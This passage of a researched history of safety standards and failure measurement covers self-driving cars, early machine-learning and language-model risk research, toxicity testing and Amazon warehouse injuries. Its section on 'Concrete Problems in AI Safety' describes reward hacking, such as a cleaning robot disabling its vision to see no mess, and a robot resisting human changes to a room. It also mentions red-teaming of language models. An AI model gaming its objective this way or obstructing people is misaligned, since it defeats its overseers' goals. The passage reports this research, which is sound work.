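An engineer could call the missing provision for pedestrians a design fault and try to fit it under ISO 26262, but ISO wrote a second standard, on what it called the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The preliminary version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), came out ten months after the crash and dealt mainly with emergency braking and driver assistance. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022 and extended the scope to every level of driving automation. In its introduction, ISO (2022) conceded that one could interpret the new failures as faults of the kind ISO 26262 covers, but said that they needed different measures because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

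The new category, functional insufficiency, has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements for the system, such as omitting an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can stay hidden until a particular situation, called the triggering condition, exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The people behind face the same danger as in the motorway example above, but nothing has broken, so injecting faults would not necessarily reveal the problem.

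ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. In direct misuse, the driver's action can itself trigger dangerous behavior. For example, a driver might switch on a highway function in a city, where the car will not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes an existing danger harder to control or its consequences worse. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep when they should be supervising the car and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt. Failure of the car to detect or prevent such misuse is also a functional insufficiency, so the designer cannot blame the driver alone. The definition of misuse excludes deliberate tampering and attempts to cause harm.

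These categories fit Tempe well. The system's lack of provision for people crossing mid-block was an insufficiency of specification, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the operator's phone use was foreseeable misuse that nothing in the car was designed to catch. (ISO 21448 applies to series-production vehicles, so it would not have covered Uber's prototype.) ISO had added new causes of injury but kept the same definition of harm.

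### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian on a well-lit crosswalk, whom the car detects reliably | Area 4: an odd-looking trailer that nobody has tested but that the car would handle correctly |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun that engineers know can blind the camera | Area 3: a reflection that nobody has yet noticed the car mistaking for an open lane |

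Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. For area 2, they can change the design, restrict where the system operates, and test the scenario again. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that area 3 is the novel part, because developers must make a case about dangers they have not identified. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that an area's size represents the number of scenarios and not the risk they pose. A small area is therefore not necessarily safe, because one common scenario can injure more people than a thousand rare ones.

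This way of thinking led engineers to build scenario libraries, collections of traffic situations to run on a test track or in a simulator while varying the weather, the light, the road and the behavior of drivers. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research on generating such scenarios automatically, including unsafe ones that nobody has thought of. But even with a very large library, engineers can't tell how much is missing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are.

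The other approach is to drive the car a long way and count its dangerous errors. A developer first decides on an acceptable rate, perhaps from accident statistics, and then works out how much driving would demonstrate it. Suppose the limit is one dangerous error per million kilometers. If errors occur independently at exactly that rate, the chance of driving *d* million kilometers without one is e^(−*d*), which falls to 5 percent when *d* is about 3. So the car must cover about 3 million kilometers without a dangerous error before the developer can say, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is below the limit. If one error occurs along the way, the distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometers. The calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout, but developers update their software often.

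Simulated miles cost little, and engineers can rerun a crash as often as they like. Uber replayed the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But the results are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. Volvo's simulation, for instance, assumed ideal sensors, so it could show what the brakes would do but not how often the sensors would miss a pedestrian in the dark.

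### Arguing that a car is safe

UL, which tests and certifies products, took a different approach in UL 4600, a standard it developed with the company Edge Case Research and published in 2020. The standard covers autonomous vehicles as whole systems. Developers must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard also includes long lists of prompts covering things developers might otherwise forget.

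A safety case for Uber's test drives would have needed a claim that the operator would step in when the software failed. It would also have needed evidence for that claim, and the recordings that supervisors rarely watched would have been an obvious place to look. (UL 4600, too, is meant for finished vehicles more than for prototypes.)

Two of UL 4600's definitions are wider than ISO's. A loss can be damage to property or the environment, or an injury to an animal, as well as harm to a person. And the risk of the vehicle as a whole has to be acceptable. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, carmakers using ISO 26262 reduce the risk from each hazard separately and call the car safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. If a car had 100 hazards, each causing one death per 10 billion kilometers, each might look negligible, but together they would cause one death every 100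 million kilometers. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the people who write the safety case also have considerable freedom to define "safe". UL 4600 led to reviews of arguments and evidence rather than a new physical test. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument but has no equivalent of the pressure gauge that a factory uses to check whether a robot passes. UL 4600's main author, Koopman, later proposed still wider definitions with Widen, after robotaxis had got in the way of emergency crews.

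### Counting disengagements

Developers did most of this testing in private. The best-known public statistic came from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report every year how often the automated system disengaged, either because the operator took over or because the system switched itself off. They also had to explain the causes in plain language.

Journalists quickly turned the reports into failure rates and rankings. Harris wrote in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that a self-driving car in California had "failed about every 3 hours" the previous year. For 2019, Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Alphabet's Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, which General Motors backed. A year later, The Robot Report called the two companies the "leaders in the clubhouse",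 each with more than 28,000 miles per disengagement.

Disengagements can differ greatly in seriousness. The examples in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* range from a driver preventing a certain collision to a driver taking over as a precaution. During Uber's drive in Tempe, the system disengaged about 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took over and switched it back on 13 seconds after the first warning. It disengaged again when she grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A simple count gives these two events equal weight. The count also depends on the operator's attention, because an operator who watches television will produce fewer disengagements than one who watches the road.

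Critics worried even more about the incentives. The NTSB cited an argument by Koopman and a co-author that a company could improve its figure by letting the system keep driving closer to the limits of what it could safely handle, while a cautious company would look worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in a comment in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". A company could look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. The law firm Fenwick added in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that the measure favored road miles over simulation, which the firm considered more informative.

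Developers largely agreed. Cruise and the startup Aurora said that disengagements were not an accurate or relevant measure of their progress, according to a Reuters story reported in MacDailyNews' *Self-driving vehicle developers complain California test data may mislead* (2020). Cruise said this even though it had one of the best disengagement records. Kyle Vogt, one of its executives, suggested in Claims Journal that reviewing large amounts of raw video would tell companies and regulators more about why disengagements happened. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise's cars went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. Cruise attributed the increase to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of it came from better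 driving.

Still, the reports gave the public some information at a time when federal safety assessments were voluntary. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California. The written explanations in the reports were often more useful than the totals. California asked eight companies for more detail about 2017. In response, Waymo, which had the lowest rate that year, admitted that one of its cars had failed to detect a signal forbidding a right turn on red (The Drive, *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings*).

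## Machine learning and language models, 2016–2022: accidents on one list, bias on another

The best-known early list of failures in machine learning, where programs learn from data or from trial and error, appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper started from an imaginary cleaning robot and defined an accident as unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its six authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, chose five problems that they wanted other researchers to be able to start experimenting on right away.

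| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking with people costs too much to do often | Throw out a lost phone along with the candy wrappers |
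| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The robot works somewhere unlike the place where it learned | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office, or wash a pet with soap |

Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gets a numerical reward for good results. A designer can subtract some reward for breaking a vase, but cannot list everything else in an office that a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the robot for any change to the room since it started, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. It might be better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but for a robot holding a heavy box, doing nothing could mean dropping it.

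"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered limiting the robot's influence with a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information its choice of action carries about what happens next. This fails too, because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit of empowerment, the same as a desk lamp switch, since each offers two choices.

### What the paper set aside

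Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and the economic effects of AI as related topics, each with a few references. They wrote that they strongly supported this work and that it overlapped with accidents, but a full overview was beyond the scope of their paper. They also avoided discussing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they thought arguments about extreme scenarios could become speculative and imprecise. Both choices made the paper more useful to researchers who wanted to run experiments soon.

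"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents broadly enough to cover problems it left off its list. If a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions and the program marks down women, the harm is unintended and comes from a badly chosen objective. It could therefore count as an accident, but the paper put fairness under related topics. (It did mention offensive text from a language model, as an example of distributional shift.) The 2006 robot standard had a similar gap between its definition and its detailed requirements. In the paper's example of an office cleaning robot, people appear mainly as the owners of things the robot might break or throw away, and none of the five problems concerns how working beside the robot for months might affect them.

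A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and effects on whole systems to the list, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024).

### How the field formed

*Concrete Problems* gave technical work to a community that had been forming since the early 2000s. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

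In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money into the field. Ahmed and several colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, wanted to know how outsiders joined a tight-knit group. Some came for funding. Ahmed said computer science professors took grants that freed them from a semester's teaching and did not ask what project the money supported.

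The study describes four mechanisms that kept the community together and spread its ideas. The first was online community-building, through web forums and career advice. Forums can also control who gets heard. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. The second mechanism was forecasting when AI will reach certain abilities. Forecasts affect which failures look urgent, since someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may see a biased hiring program as a minor problem.

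In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. His company, FTX, went bankrupt soon afterwards, and Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund would probably never pay. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest and awarded $225,000 to six entries. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it was looking for considerations that could change its views. Such prizes invite disagreement, but only on questions the funder has picked.

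Researchers in the field explain their priorities by what they think is at stake. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts which research would most reduce existential risk, and what people had done in an imagined world that avoided catastrophe. Because these questions were about existential risk and catastrophe, nobody had to argue that discrimination mattered less. The interviewer also asked what mistakes the community had made.

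Their reasons for working outside universities were more practical. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the work as "very fringe". Government agencies rarely funded it, and researchers who expected rapid progress did not want to wait months for a conference to publish their results. Krueger had also collected some less flattering reasons. Researchers had told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of this research.)

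These accounts are fairly compatible. Concern about extinction brought people in, and the forums and grants kept them talking mostly to each other. But Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety was unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, later found that AI ethics researchers also co-authored mostly with each other.

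By 2021 the word "safety" had become ambiguous. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared three areas of research by the danger each was organized around: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for robots and other systems that work with people. Its description of AI safety fits the community in Ahmed's study but not *Concrete Problems*, which used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents and avoided the subject of extinction.

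### The costs of larger language models

Researchers who worked on bias had their own conference, where Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. A language model predicts a piece of text from the text around it. They called it a stochastic parrot because it strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper.

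Some of the harms Bender and colleagues described begin before anyone uses the model. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Training a more ordinary model of the time took about as much energy as a flight across America. They also raised a possible social harm by asking whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

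Bender and colleagues also examined whose writing the models learned from. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data could make the imbalance worse. The developers of another dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to reduce the influence of sites built by and for LGBTQ people.

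Some of their examples would have fitted either list. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Nobody intended the error, and the translation was fluent enough to mislead its readers. If a cleaning robot had misjudged its surroundings with the same confidence, the mistake would have counted as an accident. Bender and colleagues differed more over the remedy. They wanted developers to budget for documenting their data, to collect only as much as they could document, and to consider whether a larger model was worth building.

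### Twenty-one risks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind compiled the most complete list of the period in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, and from news reports and civil society groups. They sorted 21 of these risks into six areas and marked each as already observed or only anticipated.

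| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; material harm from it, as in medicine or law; advice that leads users to act unethically or illegally |
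| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on a humanlike system; exploiting users' trust to get private information; stereotypes in the gender or ethnicity a product suggests |
| Automation, access and environment | Environmental damage from running models; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

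This list included harms that earlier ones had missed. Overreliance on a humanlike system comes close to relational harm, although Weidinger and colleagues worried more about users trusting bad answers or giving away secrets than about loneliness or grief. They also described a kind of stereotype that builds up over many texts. One story with a male villain harms nobody, but if a model writes a thousand stories and never makes the villain a woman, a test that scores one text at a time will miss the pattern.

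Weidinger and colleagues concentrated on the use of models, so they did not discuss the working conditions of the people who label training data. They also excluded risks that depended on superintelligence or on abilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on AI safety and existential risk. *Concrete Problems* had done the reverse, leaving fairness to other research. The researchers were less clearly divided than the topics, since one of the works the taxonomy cited on long-term risks was by Zac Kenton, who also helped write the taxonomy.

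*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks taken from many other classifications, used a later version of the DeepMind taxonomy as its starting point, partly because other researchers cited it so often.

### A score for toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already published a test for toxic language, one of the 21 risks, in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each in half. They then gave a model the first half as a prompt and had it write 25 continuations, each up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

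Gehman and colleagues scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial tool that others had trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It estimates the probability that people would find a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would leave a discussion. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the tool's scale. They then measured how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

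| Model | Prompt not toxic | Prompt toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 44% | 82% |

A prompt counted toward the 50 percent rate if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic, so the rate does not mean that half the text was toxic. If every continuation had the same chance *p* of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.5, and *p* is about 2.7 percent. The true average must have been higher, because some prompts were far riskier than others. Even a low rate matters for a product. Google's *GLaM* (2021), which reported results for a new language model on the same prompts with the same tool, called one toxic suggestion in 100 very problematic.

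Gehman and colleagues also tried to reduce the toxicity. Training GPT-2 further on nontoxic text cut its toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48 to 23 percent. Banning a list of bad words, the same list that Bender and colleagues later criticized, cut it only to 43 percent. PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal calculations while it writes, cut it to 17 percent, but that figure is not quite comparable with the others. PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to fail.

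Automatic scoring made all this possible. Running 100,000 prompts 25 times gives 2.5 million continuations for each model, and scoring them by hand at ten seconds each would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work. The tool also gives two laboratories the same score for the same sentence, as long as nobody updates it. Germany's accident insurers had wanted physical criteria for robots for much the same reason. Toxicity also shows up within 20 tokens, with no users involved. To test for overreliance, researchers would have had to recruit people and follow them for weeks, and to study declining job quality they would have needed access to workplaces. These reasons made toxicity convenient to study, but they don't show which of the 21 risks did the most damage.

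The toxicity scores were also sometimes wrong. Three of the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand and agreed with the tool on 80 percent of them, compared with 88 percent for documents written by people. They knew that such tools overestimated toxicity in sentences like "I'm a gay man" and in African American English. Bender and colleagues added that an auditor must know in advance which groups to check, and that researchers usually started from the categories in American discrimination law.

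### When detoxification did the harm

In 1984 the steel pole that pinned a worker in Michigan had been a safety device. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a much less violent example in software. They took a medium-sized version of GPT-2 and applied four methods of detoxification, all of which relied on a set of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not:

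- further training on nontoxic comments only
- PPLM, guided by a classifier that had learned from the labels
- GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text
- filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

They first measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

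where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Detoxification should raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it alone elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues paired tweets in African American English with versions in what they call White-Aligned English that had roughly the same meaning. They also collected 1,000 nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on harmless ones, and much more for some groups than for others. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

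Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With GeDi's strength set to zero, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. At high strength, an extreme case, it was almost 400 times as high. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used GeDi at a hundredth of its usual strength, because the usual strength made perplexity nearly infinite.

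They then asked people to judge the models' writing. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, had the models add 30 tokens, and showed crowdworkers each result beside one from ordinary GPT-2. Three workers compared each pair for toxicity, fluency, style and whether the text stayed on topic. The detoxified models' text was less toxic but lower in quality, and the loss of quality was greater for African American English on every measure. With all four methods, the text tended to change the subject when the prompt was in that dialect. For example, one tweet began with someone confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued the African American English version with gibberish about an unlimited number of visitors.

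The labels caused this, because crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so words for those minorities appear in them unusually often. A program trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. Further training then removes them from the model along with the insults, and the other three methods steer it away from them.

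The experiment was limited to one model, and its human ratings to 100 prompts. Crowdworkers who misjudge the dialect as toxic may also misjudge its fluency. Part of the rise in perplexity probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, though that alone would not explain the difference between dialects. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective API to select the nontoxic tweets, and this filter may have removed some of the tweets that detoxification handled worst.

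Even so, the result exposed a serious weakness in testing by toxicity score. If a model avoids African American English, and the scoring tool overestimates how toxic that dialect is, the model's score improves. A developer who looked only at the score would miss that speakers of the dialect get worse answers or have to write differently to be understood. Xu and colleagues mentioned Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They proposed better labels, which cost more, and training methods that cope with biased ones, which did not yet work well. Weidinger and colleagues took up the warning and wanted developers to check that reducing one risk did not worsen another.

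### Helpful, honest and harmless

At the end of 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims were broad enough to cover insults, bad medical advice and help with crimes. They also made the conflict between aims explicit, since an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless. The word "harmless" didn't specify which failures counted as harm, so in practice the people who rated the answers decided much of that.

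Developers also began to look for failures by attacking their own models, a practice they called red-teaming. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies, so the method still depended on an automatic score. Later that year Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to try to make a model behave badly, largely let them decide what was harmful, and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. People could find failures that no classifier had been trained to recognize, but they worked in short conversations, which are poorly suited to revealing dependence that takes months to develop.

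These results are now dated. Developers today rely mostly on large-scale red-teaming by people and other models, language models that grade the replies, and tests of dangerous abilities.

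## Robots at work, 2019–2026: strain, stress and spoken commands

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million. Kiva's low, wheeled robots carry tall racks of goods to workers, who stand at a station and add or remove items. In Amazon warehouses without them, people often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete. By October 2026 Amazon had deployed over one million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

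The robots eliminated most of the walking but not the lifting. Nicholas Anway, a law student at Harvard, described the case of Candace Dixon, whose quota gave her 11 seconds to scan and shelve each item, or about 330 items an hour. In two months she lifted nearly 100,000 items and hurt her back so badly that she could barely climb stairs. Her doctor attributed the injury entirely to the job. The limits on how hard a robot may press on a person were irrelevant to her injury, which required no contact with a robot.

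### Three comparisons that disagree

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, used yearly injury records (2016–2020) from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers to estimate how robots affected injury rates. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made someone miss work, and 77 percent more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, which publicized the study in August 2025, gives broken bones and bad falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems as examples of non-severe ones.

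The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) had been much less favorable to the robots. The center, a coalition of labor unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 percent above the 5.1 at sites without robots. Amazon said, without giving percentages, that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) and injuries that caused workers to miss work.

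Part of the disagreement is over which injuries count as serious. Everyone calls an injury severe or serious if the worker stays home. If the worker comes in and does easier tasks, known as light duty, the unions still count the injury as serious but Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe. Injuries that kept workers home can be separated from those that led to light duty in the unions' figures for warehouses that handle small and medium-sized items.

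| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Missed work, no robots | Missed work, robots | Light duty, no robots | Light duty, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because until 2019 robotic sites also had more injuries that made people miss work. The rest must come from the method or the choice of warehouses. The Strategic Organizing Center simply divided injuries by hours worked at 46 robotic sites and 20 others, and left out 34 sites because it couldn't tell whether they had robots. If the robotic sites were also busier or had newer staff, the raw rates would include the effects of those differences too. Burtch and colleagues used a statistical model and a larger set of warehouses.

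The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) reports that Amazon introduced a program in 2018 that created light-duty jobs for injured workers. Between 2018 and 2019, the rate of injuries with missed work at robotic sites fell by 1.8 and the light-duty rate rose by 1.8, so the total stayed at 7.9. The rates changed much less at sites without robots. This looks more like relabeling than safer work. If Amazon expanded light duty sooner at its robotic sites, some of the 40 percent fall and 77 percent rise in the model would come from reclassifying the same injuries.

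Even if both percentages are right, they don't determine whether robots increase the number of injuries. If *S* is the rate of severe injuries without robots and *N* is the rate of non-severe ones, robots change the total by 0.77*N* − 0.40*S*, which is an increase whenever *N* is more than about 52 percent of *S*. Applying the percentages to the unions' figures for sites without robots, including the minor injuries that the table leaves out, would raise the 2019 total from 6.2 to about 6.6 but lower the 2018 total from 5.5 to about 5.1.

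Amazon's comparison is hard to assess because the company did not say which buildings it counted as non-robotic. In 2020 its delivery stations, where workers prepare parcels for the vans, had 9.5 injuries per 100 workers, while its fulfillment centers had 6.3. Including delivery stations in the comparison group would make robotic sites look safer even if the robots had no effect on injuries. The comparison also depends on the year, because light duty rose from 20 percent of Amazon's serious injuries in 2018 to 74 percent by 2022, which would lower the rate of missed work everywhere.

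### Was it the pace?

Burtch and colleagues found better evidence about the cause by looking at the busiest weeks, such as those of Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. They compared strains with other injuries, robotic sites with older ones, and busy periods with ordinary ones, all at once. In an invented example, a robotic site has 6 more strains and 2 more cuts and bruises than usual in a busy week, while an older site has 3 more strains and 2 more cuts and bruises. The increase in strains associated with robots is then (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3. Subtracting the cuts and bruises removes a busy week's effect on injuries in general, for instance from bringing in inexperienced staff. Subtracting the older site's result removes the effect on strains at every site. Burtch and colleagues found such an increase, and the light-duty program can't easily explain it, because they sorted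 these injuries by type and not by whether anyone stayed home.

They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at sites with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to working in the older warehouses, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour. Some felt burned out and others said they would "zone out".

During the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for being slow from March to October 2020. The overall injury rate at robotic sites was 44 percent higher than at other sites in 2019, but only 14 percent higher in 2020. Amazon also introduced social distancing and, until May, unlimited unpaid leave, so relaxing the quotas may not fully explain the narrower gap.

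The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the Democratic majority's staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes two internal Amazon projects on worker injuries. Project Soteria examined what caused injuries and recommended permanent changes to time off and to how Amazon disciplined workers for slowness. Amazon's leaders refused, and a second team attributed the injuries to workers' "frailty". Project Elderwand calculated how many times a worker could repeat the picking motion before risking a back injury, and found that workers regularly exceeded that number. Amazon did not adopt the limit. The committee staff had only 285 documents from Amazon and relied heavily on workers who had chosen to come forward.

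Amazon disputes this account. A spokesperson told ABC News (*Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*) that the second team had checked Soteria's methods and found its conclusions invalid. Amazon also argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would rise as the company got faster. That is a poor test because Amazon was redesigning workstations over the same years, and such improvements could have offset the harm from speed.

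*Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports on a survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers. Those who struggled to keep up were more likely to have been injured, though an injury also makes it harder to keep up. Amazon objected that the researchers had recruited people through social media and had "an ulterior motive". A pro-labor group did help to pay for the survey, but 63 percent of the workers agreed that Amazon made safety a high priority.

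The evidence that work pace causes strain is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that robots make warehouses more dangerous overall. Outside warehouses, robots have often been associated with fewer injuries. In American data for 2005 to 2011, an extra 1.34 industrial robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers.

### Who is responsible for pace

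Robot engineers have reasons to leave strain to others besides the employer's control over pace and the ergonomists' expertise. Strain takes months to develop and may have other causes, such as a badly placed shelf. Missing data was once a good reason too, but it no longer is in warehouses like Amazon's. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how managers use data from handheld devices to compare workers' pace with targets. Scanners that record every item in effect measure pace, and Project Elderwand had proposed a limit on it.

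ISO 10218 would not have applied to Kiva's robots anyway, because it covers robot arms and ISO has a separate standard for driverless trucks. The 2025 edition still has one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the integrator, who builds the robot into a complete application. It has more detailed requirements on functional safety and new ones on cybersecurity, but it doesn't limit how many parts an hour a person may have to handle. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines, lists repetitive activity as an ergonomic hazard, so a careful integrator should consider it, but the buyer can still raise the pace later. Amazon has less of an excuse than most companies, because it makes the robots, installs them and sets the quotas.

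The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, deals with pace more directly. Manufacturers must reduce the operator's fatigue and physical and psychological stress as far as possible, and one of the principles they must take into account is "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". The older machinery directive already contained that phrase, but the new regulation adds a requirement to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine when people share a space or work with it. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer, and so can one that substantially modifies a machine. A separate 1989 directive requires employers to adapt work to the individual and specifically mentions work at a predetermined rate. None of these laws sets a numerical limit, so an inspector who thought a quota too high would have to argue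 the case without one.

In the United States, the pace of work falls mainly under labor law. OSHA issued a general ergonomics rule in 2000, but Congress repealed it a few months later and barred OSHA from writing a similar one without new legislation. GAO's *Worker Safety and Health*, an audit for Congress, found that OSHA rarely identifies or addresses ergonomic hazards in warehouses. OSHA can still cite employers under their general duty to keep workers safe. In 2022 it began inspecting seven Amazon warehouses and later cited the company for 22 tasks done by almost 1,600 workers. Its proposed remedies included less repetition, more breaks and, where necessary, shorter hours. Washington State's inspectors went further and linked injuries directly to Amazon's pace and its system of monitoring and discipline. Amazon contested these citations, then settled the federal cases in December 2024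 and agreed to company-wide ergonomic measures.

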